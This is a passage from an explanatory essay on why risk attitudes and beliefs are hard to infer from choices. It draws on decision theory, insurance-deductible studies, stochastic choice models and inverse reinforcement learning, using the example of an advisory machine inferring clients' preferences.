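If we replace p with any other probability q between 0 and 1, multiply u_dead by p/q, and multiply u_alive by (1 − p)/(1 − q), every plan keeps the same value. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) shows that this holds for any number of states. Once utility can vary with the state, any list of positive probabilities that adds up to 1 fits the person's choices equally well.

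Even an observer who saw every choice that Anna and Ben could ever make could not tell them apart. New information would not help either. If a medical test whose accuracy they agree on comes back clear, both will lower their estimates of the chance of dying and still make the same choice about every later purchase. But suppose a machine has actuarial tables showing that this chance is 1% for both, and cover costs $15 per $1,000. Anna should buy it, because it is worth $19.80 to her. Ben should not, because he would pay no more than $9.90 if he knew the true probability. A machine that treats them alike will therefore give one of them bad advice.

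Some kinds of state-dependent utility do show up in a person's choices. In an example from Karni and Schmeidler, a person is neutral about risk while alive but cautious about the money they leave behind, which they value at its square root. They choose between two bets on the same prize. One pays if an event with a 5% chance occurs while they are alive, and the other pays if an event with a 33% chance occurs and they die. For a prize of $100 they prefer the 5% chance, since 0.05 × 100 is 5 and 0.33 × √100 is only 3.3. For a prize of $25 the two figures are 1.25 and 1.65, so they prefer the 33% chance. An observer who used these bets to infer which event the person thought more likely would get a different answer for each prize.

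Savage excludes such cases with a postulate, P4, which requires that the size of the prize not affect which event a person prefers to bet on. Anna's choices satisfy P4 because a dollar is worth exactly twice as much to her in one state as in the other, however large the prize. Savage's method would therefore give her a unique probability of dying, 1.98%, which is not the probability she believes.

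Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes an expert on a foreign country's politics who thinks a certain candidate will win an election, but also that his victory would be such a disaster that money would no longer matter to her. She will therefore bet on his opponent, so anyone who tries to learn from her bets will expect the wrong result. Baccelli also discusses a case that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter, in which a man's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. If her death would make him more cautious about money, his bets on the operation may violate P4. If he would instead turn to prayer and regard money as a burden, his bets would imply that he thinks an impossible event is more likely than her death.

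Neither reaction is irrational. As Baccelli points out, the measurement method requires P4, but a reasonable person need not satisfy it.

Savage's method still fails even if we reasonably treat $1,000 for a bereaved family as a different outcome from $1,000 for a family with two incomes. The method compares bets that pay the same outcome in different states, and no bet can pay "money to a widow" in a state where her husband is alive.

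The same problem arises with portfolios. Kenneth Arrow showed in the 1960s that a risk-averse person will put at least a little money into a risky asset exactly when they expect it to beat the safe one. But an observer can't conclude from this that everyone who holds stocks expects them to do well, because a dollar may be worth more to some people in a boom. Suppose someone gives the 26% gain only a 30% chance, and so expects stocks to lag the safe asset by 2% on average. They will still want some stocks if a dollar is worth twice as much to them in a boom, perhaps because their rent goes up.

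Karni and Schmeidler restore Arrow's result by choosing the probabilities under which an extra dollar is equally valuable in every state, given the person's present wealth. The 64 cents that the three investors would pay for their ticket gives a probability of this kind. Karni and Schmeidler acknowledge that these probabilities may differ from the person's beliefs and can change with the person's wealth.

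### Assuming that people's beliefs are correct

Economists have usually dealt with unknown beliefs by assuming rational expectations, which means that people know the true probabilities. The machine made this assumption when it attributed a forecast of 6% to all three investors. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, calls the assumption implausible in many settings, because people face the same problems of inference as economists, who often can't work out the true probabilities themselves.

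The three investors could all have studied the same data. If volatility is 20% and stocks have beaten the safe asset by an average of 6% a year for a century, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%, so the pessimist and the optimist are both being reasonable.

Manski's first illustration is the decision to go to college. Some researchers had assumed that students expect to earn what earlier graduates earned on average, and others that students take their own ability into account and know how it affects income. Suppose that students ignore their ability when they estimate how much college would raise their income. A researcher who assumes that they consider it may conclude that they don't care about the financial return, since those with the most to gain seem no keener to enrol than anyone else.

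His other illustration is the ultimatum game, a standard experiment in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have read this as a preference for fairness. Manski considers two kinds of proposer, one who wants as much money as possible and one who cares equally about both players' payoffs. For each kind, he considers three beliefs about how likely the second player is to accept. If the sum is $100, the proposers make the following offers.

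| Believed chance that the other player accepts | Offer by a selfish proposer | Offer by a fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for $0 to 100% for $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six proposers offer $50, and two of those four are selfish. A selfish proposer who fears a refusal makes the same offer as a generous one, so the offer alone doesn't show what the proposer wants. Manski concludes that economists cannot credibly explain decisions under uncertainty from choice data alone, and he proposes also asking people how likely they think each outcome is.

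### Distorted weights or distorted beliefs?

A pessimist can also look like someone who knows the true probabilities but gives bad outcomes extra weight. The client who values the gamble between $50,000 and $150,000 at $75,000 might have a straight utility function and give bad outcomes no extra weight, but believe that the chance of getting $150,000 is only 25%.

Just and Just (2016), in *Empirical Identification of Behavioral Choice Models under Risk*, show that models of unusual preferences and models of mistaken perceptions are mathematically equivalent when researchers estimate them from risky choices. Very different combinations of preferences and perceptions fit the same data, so they call estimates of Arrow and Pratt's measures of risk aversion arbitrary. They argue that a gamble's certainty equivalent and risk premium avoid this problem and are enough to judge people's welfare.

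Home and car insurance provide some of the best evidence on how much of people's caution comes from the way they treat probabilities. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) studied 4,170 US households that had bought both kinds of policy from the same company in 2005 or 2006. Each household chose three deductibles, the part of a loss that the customer pays: one for collisions, one for other damage to the car and one for the home. The study estimated each household's chance of making a claim from the claims of more than 400,000 households. The chances averaged 6.9% for collisions, 2.1% for other damage to the car and 8.4% for the home.

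The households could choose among more than two deductibles, which allowed the researchers to separate curved utility from distorted probabilities. Suppose that a household with a 5% chance of a claim pays $200 for a policy with a $1,000 deductible, and would pay up to $50 more to lower the deductible to $500, although this saves it only $25 on average. The household might be neutral about risk but treat the 5% chance as 10%, or it might use the correct 5% and have a curved utility function. A further cut from $500 to $250 would distinguish the two explanations. A household that treats 5% as 10% would pay up to $25 for this cut, while one with curved utility would pay only up to $18.61, because it minds a risk less when the possible loss is smaller.

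Barseghyan and colleagues found that households acted as if a 2% chance of a claim were 8%, a 5% chance 11% and a 10% chance 16%. A model with only these distortions fitted the choices better than one with only curved utility, though distortion and curvature each made a statistically significant contribution. Two other theories, in which people dread falling short of what they expected, could not explain the pattern alone, because they imply that the distortion approaches zero as the probability does.

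The estimated curvature depended heavily on what the researchers assumed about probabilities. They measured it by the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, which is γ divided by wealth. The coefficient was 0.0129 when they assumed that households used the correct probabilities, and 0.00064, about a twentieth of that, when they allowed for distortions. For a household with $33,000, the average wealth they assumed in one check, these figures correspond to a γ of about 426 and about 21. In that check, they held γ constant across levels of wealth and still allowed for distortions, and γ averaged 0.37 in one version and 0.21 in another. The estimated distortions remained large throughout. A machine that estimated only γ from these records could therefore get very different values depending on the model.

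Households differed mainly in how much of their caution came from curvature and how much from distortion. Those with more curvature tended to have less distortion, with a correlation of −0.49. Two households that seem equally cautious about their deductibles may therefore have very different utility functions. The model also left much unexplained. In the researchers' simulations, random variation changed about half of the households' decisions, though usually by only one step on the menu.

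Even this large data set can't show whether the households overweighted the probabilities or misjudged them. A household that treats a 5% chance as 11% may know that the chance is 5%, or may really think it is 11%. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, explain why. In their model, a policy has only two outcomes, a claim or no claim, and its value is

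ω × u(wealth after a claim) + (1 − ω) × u(wealth with no claim)

We can estimate ω, the weight a person puts on a claim, from the data. Caution and pessimism could each make ω 11% when the true chance is 5%, so both explanations predict the same choice for every deductible. Telling them apart requires gambles with more outcomes. Barseghyan and colleagues think misperception can't be the explanation in a laboratory, where the experimenter states the probabilities. Just and Just are less confident that experiments can settle the question.

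An adviser needs to know whether a household is mistaken about a risk or knowingly gives it extra weight. Suppose that lowering the deductible from $1,000 to $500 costs $40, and that the household is otherwise neutral about risk but treats its 5% chance of a claim as 10%. If it has the chance wrong, it will value the reduction at $25 once it learns the truth, and it should keep its $40. If it knows the chance and gives it double weight, the reduction is still worth $50 to it, and a machine that declined on its behalf would be overruling its attitude to risk.

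*Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, a survey by Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018), gives an example in which every household faces a 5% chance of losing $10,000. Everyone buys full insurance at a price of $1,000, and nobody does at $2,000. Curved utility alone can explain this demand, but so can a milder curve if households treat the 5% chance as 10%. The two explanations can still imply different demand for a new product.

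A regulator then requires every policy to have a deductible of $2,500. In this model, a household that would pay $1,500 for full insurance would pay about $1,337 for the new policy if curved utility explains all of its caution, but only about $1,224 if the household doubles the probability of a loss. A household with more strongly curved utility would pay more because it cares most about avoiding the largest losses, which the new policy still mostly covers.

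The survey also gives some reason to doubt Just and Just's claim that certainty equivalents are enough for judging welfare. If people overpay for insurance because they overestimate the risk, someone has to decide whether to judge their welfare by their own probabilities or by more accurate ones. If the client has the odds wrong, the $75,000 price is a poor guide to what the gamble is worth to them, even if it is exactly what they would accept.

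### When the person may be making mistakes

All of these results assume that people choose well given their beliefs and their attitude to risk. Rawat and Rust name this assumption as the basis on which both economics and inverse reinforcement learning infer preferences from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without it. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour:

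planner(reward function) = behaviour

The planner contains all of the person's biases, false beliefs and limits of foresight. The machine sees only the behaviour and has to work out both of the other parts. An investor who keeps 50% in stocks could then be any of the following:

- someone with a γ of 3 who has correct beliefs and chooses well
- someone with a γ of 1.5 who is too pessimistic about stocks
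- someone with no preferences at all who holds half in stocks regardless
- someone whose preferences are the exact reverse of the realist's, and who always picks the option they like least.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants fits every reward function. They assume the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a machine can identify a utility function from behaviour in every possible environment. The two results are compatible because Lazzati and Metelli assume that the person plans perfectly and knows the true probabilities, so the planner is known in advance.

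If the machine can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under at least one of them is at least half of the greatest possible loss.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this won't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Reversing a person's preferences and the planner together takes only a few extra symbols, so the investor who always picks the option they like least is about as simple as the realist. The investor with no preferences is simpler still, since the program only has to describe the behaviour. A realistic account of a person is much longer, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for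 chocolate more than what they would pay for wine.

This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. The results about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. No designer of financial software would take seriously the idea that a client wants the worst portfolio on offer. But people rule out that idea by relying on assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that they can't come from observing behaviour alone.

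People agree on many of these assumptions, but not all. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's lotteries. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Two machines will infer different attitudes to risk from the same choices if one treats probability weighting as a mistake and the other treats it as part of what the person wants. The assumption that clients prefer more money to less is much less controversial, and it rules out the investor with reversed preferences. It does not separate the pessimist from the realist, because both want more money. They differ in what they expect from stocks and how much risk they will accept.

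## What else can be mistaken for an attitude to risk?

Even with completely accurate information about a person's beliefs, a machine could misjudge their attitude to risk. It might draw the wrong conclusion from inconsistent choices, or fail to account for what the person can fall back on if a risk goes badly. It might also have data only on the small risks they take, which are a poor guide to how they treat large ones.

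### When more caution looks like less

People who face the same choice twice often choose differently, so a machine needs a rule for how often someone will pick the option they like less. The usual rule is called softmax, and Singh and colleagues used a version of it for their drivers. For a choice between a gamble and a sure sum, it is

chance of gambling = e^(k × EU of the gamble) / (e^(k × EU of the gamble) + e^(k × u(sure sum)))

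where a higher k means fewer mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes this rule, applied to sequences of decisions, as the model that the two fields in its title share.

Softmax can predict that more cautious people gamble more often, when they ought to gamble less often. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) give the example of a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60. The table applies softmax to this choice with k = 1, treating the prize as all the money the person has. The last column uses a different rule, which Apesteguia and Ballester recommend instead.

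| γ | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Chance of gambling, softmax | Chance of gambling, noise in γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.26 | $4.35 | 39% | 48% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 25% | 42% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% | 36% |
| 1.15 | $1.37 | 25% | 28% |
| 3 | $1.05 | 39% | 6% |
| 10 | $1.01 | 48% | under 1% |

A person with a γ of 3 would sell the gamble for $1.05, yet softmax predicts that they will choose it over $5 in 39% of cases. It predicts the same for a person with a γ of 0.26. If a machine sees someone gamble 39 times out of 100, both values fit, and more observations of the same choice won't show which is right. But in the portfolio example, an investor with a γ of 3 keeps half their savings in stocks, while one with a γ of 0.26 would borrow nearly five times their savings to buy more of them.

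Softmax adds the same amount of noise to every utility function, but the differences in utility shrink as γ rises. Increasing the sure sum from $5 to $6 adds 1 to utility when γ is 0, but only 0.006 when γ is 3. For a very cautious person, the noise is much larger than the differences, so the predicted choice approaches a coin toss.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that, with the standard utility functions, every pair of gambles in which cautious people prefer one and bold people the other has a turning point, beyond which a higher γ makes the riskier gamble more likely to be chosen. In the example, the turning point is 0.75 whatever the value of k, although changing k alters the percentages. A machine that keeps k at 1 will therefore estimate a γ of 0.75 for someone who never gambles, however cautious they really are.

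Larger prizes make this worse, because they move the turning point towards the γ at which the two options are equally good, about 0.19 here. The problem also arises with ordinary gambles. Apesteguia and Ballester calculated the turning point for 36 pairs of lotteries from an earlier experiment. These pairs resemble the rows of Holt and Laury's list, and the turning point was below 1 for 27 of them.

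Their remedy is to put the noise in γ instead of in the utilities. In this random-parameter model, a person's γ varies a little from one choice to the next, and each time they take whichever option is better at that moment's γ. The $60 gamble is better whenever γ falls below 0.19. Someone whose γ is usually 3 will rarely drop that low, so the chance of gambling falls steadily down the last column. (The column assumes that the variation follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1.)

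The choice of rule also affects estimates from real data. For the 253 people in the earlier experiment, a model with noise in the utilities gave a γ of 0.66 and the random-parameter model gave 0.75. For the most cautious participants the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, so the standard method erred most for them. *Random Discounted Expected Utility* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Gutiérrez-Daza, 2023) extended the random-parameter model to choices that also involve waiting. The extended model fitted people's answers to lists of such choices better than models with noise in the utilities did. Its estimates for individuals also agreed closely with the rows at which they switched lotteries, while the other models' estimates agreed only weakly and were sometimes implausible.

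A natural alternative is to keep softmax but let some people make more mistakes than others. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, prove that this can't remove the problem. They use probit, which is similar to softmax, to compare a person with a γ of 0.8 who makes fairly few mistakes and one with a γ of 0.3 who makes more. Offered $14 for certain or an even chance of $6 or $22, the first takes the sure sum 64% of the time and the second 63%, which correctly ranks the first as more cautious. Tripling all the sums changes these figures to 68% and 77%, so the second wrongly seems more cautious. The problem remains even if the amount of noise also varies from one choice to another, as long as similar choices have similar noise.

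Sung and Wincelberg blame the utility functions for these reversals and recommend others, such as the sum of two power functions, that don't force them. They also point out that, in the random-parameter model, a person whose γ never falls below zero would always take the safer of two options with the same average. Real people sometimes take the riskier one, so researchers usually add a small chance of a random choice to the model.

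A machine also can't simply use one kind of data to estimate the noise in another. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) finds substantially more noise in people's choices between options than in the values they state for those options.

### Something to fall back on

A person may also take risks because someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose that a client has a γ of 3, and so values an even chance of $50,000 or $150,000 at $67,100, but their parents would top them up to $80,000 if they ended with less. For the client, the gamble is now an even chance of $80,000 or $150,000, which at γ = 3 is worth $99,800. That is almost exactly the original gamble's average of $100,000, so a machine with no information about the parents would infer that the client is risk neutral.

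| Least the client can end up with | Client's price for the gamble | γ the machine infers |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (no help) | $67,100 | 3 |
| $60,000 | $78,800 | 1.6 |
| $80,000 | $99,800 | 0.01 |
| $90,000 | $109,100 | −0.75 |

With a guarantee of $90,000, the client even seems to enjoy risk. Their utility function is the same in every row.

Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, develop a general theory of such cases. An outside option is something a person can switch to after seeing how a risk turned out. In their model it may be uncertain or unavailable, and the person values each outcome x at the average of

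max(v(x), k)

where v is their true utility function and k is the utility of the outside option. Since the outside option replaces only the bad outcomes, it makes the person less averse to risk in every case. Curello and colleagues call the attitude that shows in the person's choices their effective risk attitude.

More surprisingly, they prove that the converse also holds. Under mild conditions, any reduction in risk aversion could have come from some outside option. A person's choices therefore give a lower bound on their true risk aversion and say nothing more about it. The simplest case is a person whose absolute risk aversion, γ divided by wealth, is the same at every level of wealth. For a suitable kind of outside option,

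effective risk aversion = true risk aversion − λ

where λ is higher when the outside option is better. If someone's choices imply a figure of 0.00002, which corresponds to a γ of 2 at $100,000, they may have that attitude and no outside option. But their true figure could also be 0.00005, with a λ of 0.00003. Since choices don't reveal λ either, a machine has to find out about the outside option in some other way.

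Such options are common. Curello and colleagues mention personal bankruptcy, public health care, disaster relief and the chance to retrain after choosing the wrong occupation. Companies also have limited liability, which Adam Smith thought encouraged people to risk money they would never have risked in a private partnership.

A machine that mistakes the effective attitude for the true one will go wrong if the help ends. Using a γ of 0.01, it would put as much as it could into stocks, when the client would want only half there. It can also go wrong while the help continues. If the client is offered an even chance of $90,000 or $110,000, the promise of $80,000 makes no difference, because neither outcome falls below it. The client values this gamble at $98,500, but the machine values it at nearly $100,000.

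The lower bound can be wrong, because the theory assumes that the person knows the probabilities and that the outside option doesn't depend on how the gamble turns out. A pessimist can seem more cautious than they are, as in the previous section. So can someone with an insecure job, because other risks in a person's life can make them less willing to take a new one, although they can also have the opposite effect. And parents whose own savings are in stocks may be unable to help after a crash, when the client would need them.

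### Small bets and large ones

Suppose that a client with $20,000 refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. If curved utility is the only reason, their γ must be at least about 18. The portfolio formula then gives

w* = 0.06 / (18 × 0.04) = 8.3%

so a machine that had learned γ from this bet would keep less than $1,700 of the client's money in stocks. For someone with $100,000 the figure is about 90, as in the first section, which also means less than $1,700 in stocks. In a similar calculation, Rabin (1999), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, arrives at about $1,600, however much the person has to invest. Many people think that investors are too cautious, he remarks, but nobody thinks they are as cautious as that.

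Rabin's theorem, introduced in the first section, shows that no other utility function would avoid the problem. It assumes only that the person likes money and that an extra dollar never becomes more valuable to them as they get richer. If they would refuse this bet at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least an eleventh with every $210 added to their wealth. After $10,000, it is at most about 1% of its starting value.

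Supposing that the person would accept the bet once they were rich doesn't help much. Rabin considers someone who refuses the bet whenever they have less than $300,000, and assumes nothing about what they do when they have more. He calculates that with $290,000 this person would turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $718,190.

Estimates of γ therefore depend on the size of the risks in the data. In the previous section, households' choices of deductible implied a γ of about 426, assuming they used the correct probabilities. With that γ, the portfolio formula would give a stock holding of 0.35%. The size of the risks can also distort comparisons between people. If a machine has seen one client insure a phone and another choose a pension fund, it may rank the first as far more cautious only because the phone was the smaller risk.

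A machine that makes many small decisions for someone can also err by treating each one separately. The economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. Under expected utility, someone who would refuse this bet at every level of wealth they might reach should also refuse a hundred such bets together. But the hundred bets pay $5,000 on average, with about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money, and hardly anyone would turn them down. A machine that inferred a very high γ from the single refusal would decline all hundred.

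Rabin thinks the main reason people refuse small bets is loss aversion, the extra weight on losses in prospect theory. Someone who counts losses double treats a bet to lose $100 or win $110 as if it were a bet to lose $200 or win $110, and refuses it. They would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning anything above $2,000, which is cautious but not absurd. This explanation requires that people judge each bet by its gains and losses instead of by the total wealth it leads to. Replacing expected utility with another theory may not be enough on its own, since Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments like Rabin's apply to such theories in general.

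### How far a false model can mislead

In each of these cases the machine uses a false model of how the person chooses, which researchers call misspecification. No model of human behaviour is entirely true, so it matters whether a slightly false one gives slightly wrong answers or very wrong ones. Skalse and Abate (2024) study this mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure how far an inferred reward function is from the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the two rank all policies in the same order. At 0.5 they are almost unrelated, and at 1 they are opposites.

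One common mistake, assuming the wrong amount of noise, doesn't stop a machine that uses softmax from ranking every policy correctly, because it only multiplies all the rewards by the same number. But it can make the machine infer the wrong γ, because no change in γ amounts to multiplying every utility by the same number. Suppose that someone takes the $60 gamble 25% of the time. With k = 1, a machine infers a γ of 0.5 or 1.15. If it wrongly assumes that k is 2, it infers 0.29 or 2.4.

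Mistakes about a person's patience are much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that if the machine's discount factor β is wrong by any amount, however small, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward will be within 0.5 of the true one. This is because the bonuses Φ and matching charges described earlier cancel, leaving behaviour unchanged, only if β is right. Suppose the person's β is 0.95 and the machine uses 0.96. The machine treats a reward function that includes a Φ of 1,000 for some state as equivalent to one without it. But under the person's own β, the first function includes a charge of 10 points for every later visit to that state, which could easily outweigh everything they care about. The same problem arises if the machine is slightly wrong about the transition probabilities.

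Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny change in observed behaviour can completely reverse the inferred reward. If a person prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 on the reward scale, softmax with k = 1 predicts that they will choose tea 50.25% of the time. If they prefer coffee by the same amount, the figure for tea is 49.75%. This result is less alarming than the others, since it concerns people who hardly care either way. In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such reward functions are unlikely and suggest excluding them.

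They also list risk neutrality among the false assumptions in most work on inverse reinforcement learning. A machine may get no warning that such an assumption has failed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that when a person doesn't behave as the model assumes, the method still produces a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's own.

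These theorems describe the worst case among all possible reward functions, and a machine that starts with a good deal of correct information can do better. An investor's reward is money, which rules out bonuses of 1,000 points. If the machine's estimate of expected returns is 10% too high, the portfolio formula makes its estimate of γ only 10% too high. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 empirical study in which false models led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

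*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers a more hopeful result. If a person behaves in every environment as the model predicts for some reward function close to their real one, the inferred reward works about as well in new environments as the person's own behaviour does. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that, under the softmax model, a machine can be sure of a small error only when the person's behaviour meets a condition like this.

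The client with generous parents fails that condition, but this is hard to detect. By Curello and colleagues' theory, the client behaves exactly like an expected utility maximiser who has a different utility function and no outside option, so the machine's model can fit every choice perfectly. But that utility function is flat below $80,000, where the client's real one is steepest.

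## What evidence can separate risk attitude from belief?

The pessimist, the realist and the optimist all keep half their savings in stocks, so their portfolios alone can't show what each of them expects or how much risk each will accept. To tell them apart, a machine could observe how much each would pay for a gamble whose odds they all know. Their expectations about stocks don't affect that amount, so it depends only on their attitude to risk. Once the machine has measured that attitude, it can work out each person's expectations from their portfolio.

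### Bets with known odds

For the first step, suppose the machine asks each investor what sure amount would be as good as a coin flip that leaves them with either $50,000 or $150,000. Each amount corresponds to a single γ. For the second step, the machine solves the portfolio formula for μ, which gives μ = γw*σ², and puts in the γ it found, the 50% share and the 20% volatility.

| Investor | Price of the coin flip | γ | Expected excess return |
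|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | $80,400 | 1.5 | 3% |
| Realist | $67,100 | 3 | 6% |
| Optimist | $60,600 | 4.5 | 9% |

This works only if the investors treat a coin flip and the stock market alike, and if curved utility explains all of their caution. The size of the gamble is also a problem. Nobody will offer clients a real coin flip for $100,000, and people seem to take more risk when large stakes are imaginary. A γ estimated from small bets can't go into the portfolio formula, but experimenters can avoid this problem by using the same stakes in both steps.

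Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, did this with 140 students at the University of Central Florida in the week before the 2008 US presidential election. Each student made 45 choices between lotteries with stated odds and prizes of up to $100. They also bet on real events, such as which party would win. The bets used scoring rules, which pay people according to how close their stated probability comes to what happens. Under one of these rules, a student who reported a probability r for an event received

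$100 − $100 × (1 − r)² if it happened

$100 − $100 × r² if it did not.

A report of 75% paid $93.75 or $43.75, while a report of 50% paid $75 either way. A risk-neutral person does best by reporting exactly what they believe. A cautious person moves their report towards 50%, because this narrows the gap between the two payments.

If we know how cautious the person is, we can undo this shift. For someone who reports 75%, the believed probability p satisfies

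p / (1 − p) = 0.75 / 0.25 × (93.75 / 43.75)^γ

if we treat the payment as all the money they have. At γ = 0.5 the right-hand side is 4.39, so p is 81%. The lottery choices usually leave some doubt about γ, and this carries over to the belief. Six safe choices on Holt and Laury's list put γ between 0.41 and 0.68, for example, which puts p between 80% and 83%.

Andersen and colleagues estimated risk attitudes and beliefs jointly, by finding the values that made both sets of choices most probable. They did this once assuming expected utility and once assuming a rank-dependent theory.

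| Event | Average report | Belief, expected utility | Belief, probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama wins | 71% | 80% | 93% |
| Winner leads by 5 points or more | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| Winner leads by 10 points or more | 28% | 18% | 5% |

The price of a bet on Obama in a well-known prediction market implied a chance of about 85% that week, so the raw figure of 71% was probably too low. The two theories' estimates differ by 13 points. The lottery choices fitted the weighting theory better, which favours its estimate of 93%, but nobody has an independent record of what the students believed.

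Treating the estimated attitudes as exact would also have made the beliefs look more certain than they were. For the 5-point lead, it would have reduced the standard error of one estimate from 7.9 to 5.4 percentage points. These are group estimates based on thousands of choices, and a machine that serves one client has far fewer. Andersen and colleagues also acknowledge that people may dislike not knowing the odds, as most people do with Ellsberg's urns. The method would count that dislike as part of the belief.

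### Ramsey's method for people who weight probabilities

A machine can avoid choosing between theories of risk if it compares bets with bets. The idea builds on an essay of 1926 by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed measuring belief by the odds at which a person will bet. In Ramsey's method, the observer finds a sure outcome that the person likes exactly as much as a bet on some event. The probability is then

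p = [u(sure outcome) − u(losing)] / [u(winning) − u(losing)]

This works for Alice from the coin example in the first section. Bob weights a chance of one half at only 0.1, so the formula gives that weight instead of his belief.

Neth extends the method to people like Bob by starting with a lottery that the person considers fair. Suppose Bob doesn't mind which of 100 tickets carries a prize. He must then give every ticket the same weight. Since his weights always rise with probability, equal weights mean equal probabilities, so he must think each ticket has a 1% chance. The observer now knows the probabilities Bob assigns to these events, without having assumed anything about how strongly he weights them.

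Suppose Bob will pay 40 cents for a bet that yields a dollar if it rains tomorrow. Ramsey's formula would put the chance of rain at 40%. But if Bob likes this bet exactly as much as one that yields a dollar if any of 76 tickets wins a fair 100-ticket lottery, he must think the chance of rain is 76%. The observer can also trace out Bob's whole weighting function by finding what he would pay for bets on 1 ticket, 2 tickets and so on. This requires knowing his utility function, which Neth takes as given, and finding it exactly would take infinitely many steps.

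Comparing bets in this way can expose the problem of unknown odds, though it doesn't remove it. Someone might match a bet on red from Ellsberg's mixed urn with 40 tickets out of 100, and do the same for a bet on black. The two chances should add up to 100%. If they add up to 80%, the machine can tell that it has measured something other than a probability.

### Asking people what they expect

Asking people for their beliefs takes far less effort. Manski (2017) argues for doing so in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, starting with the weakness of the alternative, which is to assume that people's beliefs are correct. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had defended that assumption by pointing out that an expert pool player can predict where a ball will go without knowing any physics. Manski replies that a pool player practises the same shots in stable conditions,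 which people choosing a college or a pension can rarely do.

The question should ask for a number, because people differ in what they mean by "very likely". A machine might ask an investor how likely stocks are to beat the safe asset over the next year, and how likely they are to fall short of it by more than 14%. If returns follow a normal distribution, the realist should answer 62% and 16%. The machine can use these answers to calculate an expected excess return of 6% and a volatility of 20%, and the 50% share then gives a γ of 3.

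Researchers have used the same combination of stated beliefs and choices outside finance. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) cites a study by Delavande that used women's own estimates of their chances of becoming pregnant, along with their choice of contraception, to estimate how they valued the possible outcomes.

Manski warns that people round their answers. If the realist rounds to 60% and 20%, the implied volatility rises to about 24% and the inferred γ falls to 2.1. Some people have no precise probabilities to report, and others may mix their preferences into their answers. A cautious client who gives worse odds than they believe will look like a pessimist with a low γ. If the machine then replaces their forecast with its own, it will buy more stocks than they want.

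Manski also recommends recording how expectations change after surprising events. If a client cuts their stocks from 50% to 25% of their portfolio after a crash, they may have halved the return they expect, or their γ may have doubled from 3 to 6. Asking for their expectations before and after the crash would help show which.

### Several choices, one attitude

A machine that cannot offer bets or ask questions may still have records of a person's choices in several areas of life. It can combine these records if it assumes that the person's attitude to risk is the same in each area. *Inference under stability of risk preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum, 2016) applied this assumption to the 4,170 households whose home and car insurance the earlier studies had examined.

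A household's choice of deductible can put upper and lower bounds on the weight it gives to a claim. For example, a household with linear utility might have a choice of deductibles of $250, $200 and $100. Lowering the deductible from $250 to $200 costs $6, and lowering it again to $100 costs another $18. If the household chooses $200, the $50 reduction must be worth at least $6 to it and the further $100 reduction at most $18, so its weight on a claim lies between 12% and 18%.

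Suppose the true chance of this claim is 7% and the chance of a home claim is 8%. If the household's choice of home policy implied a weight between 5% and 10%, no straight utility function combined with weights that rise with the true risk could explain both choices.

For 3,629 of the households, some combination of one utility curve and three weights could explain all three choices. About four in five of these households fitted a straight utility function with weights that rise with the risk, and two in five fitted curved utility with correct probabilities, so many fitted both. Nearly half could be explained only with distorted probabilities, while fewer than one in twenty needed curved utility. Barseghyan and colleagues did not assume how attitudes are distributed across the population, which makes their result more convincing than an estimate that depends on such an assumption.

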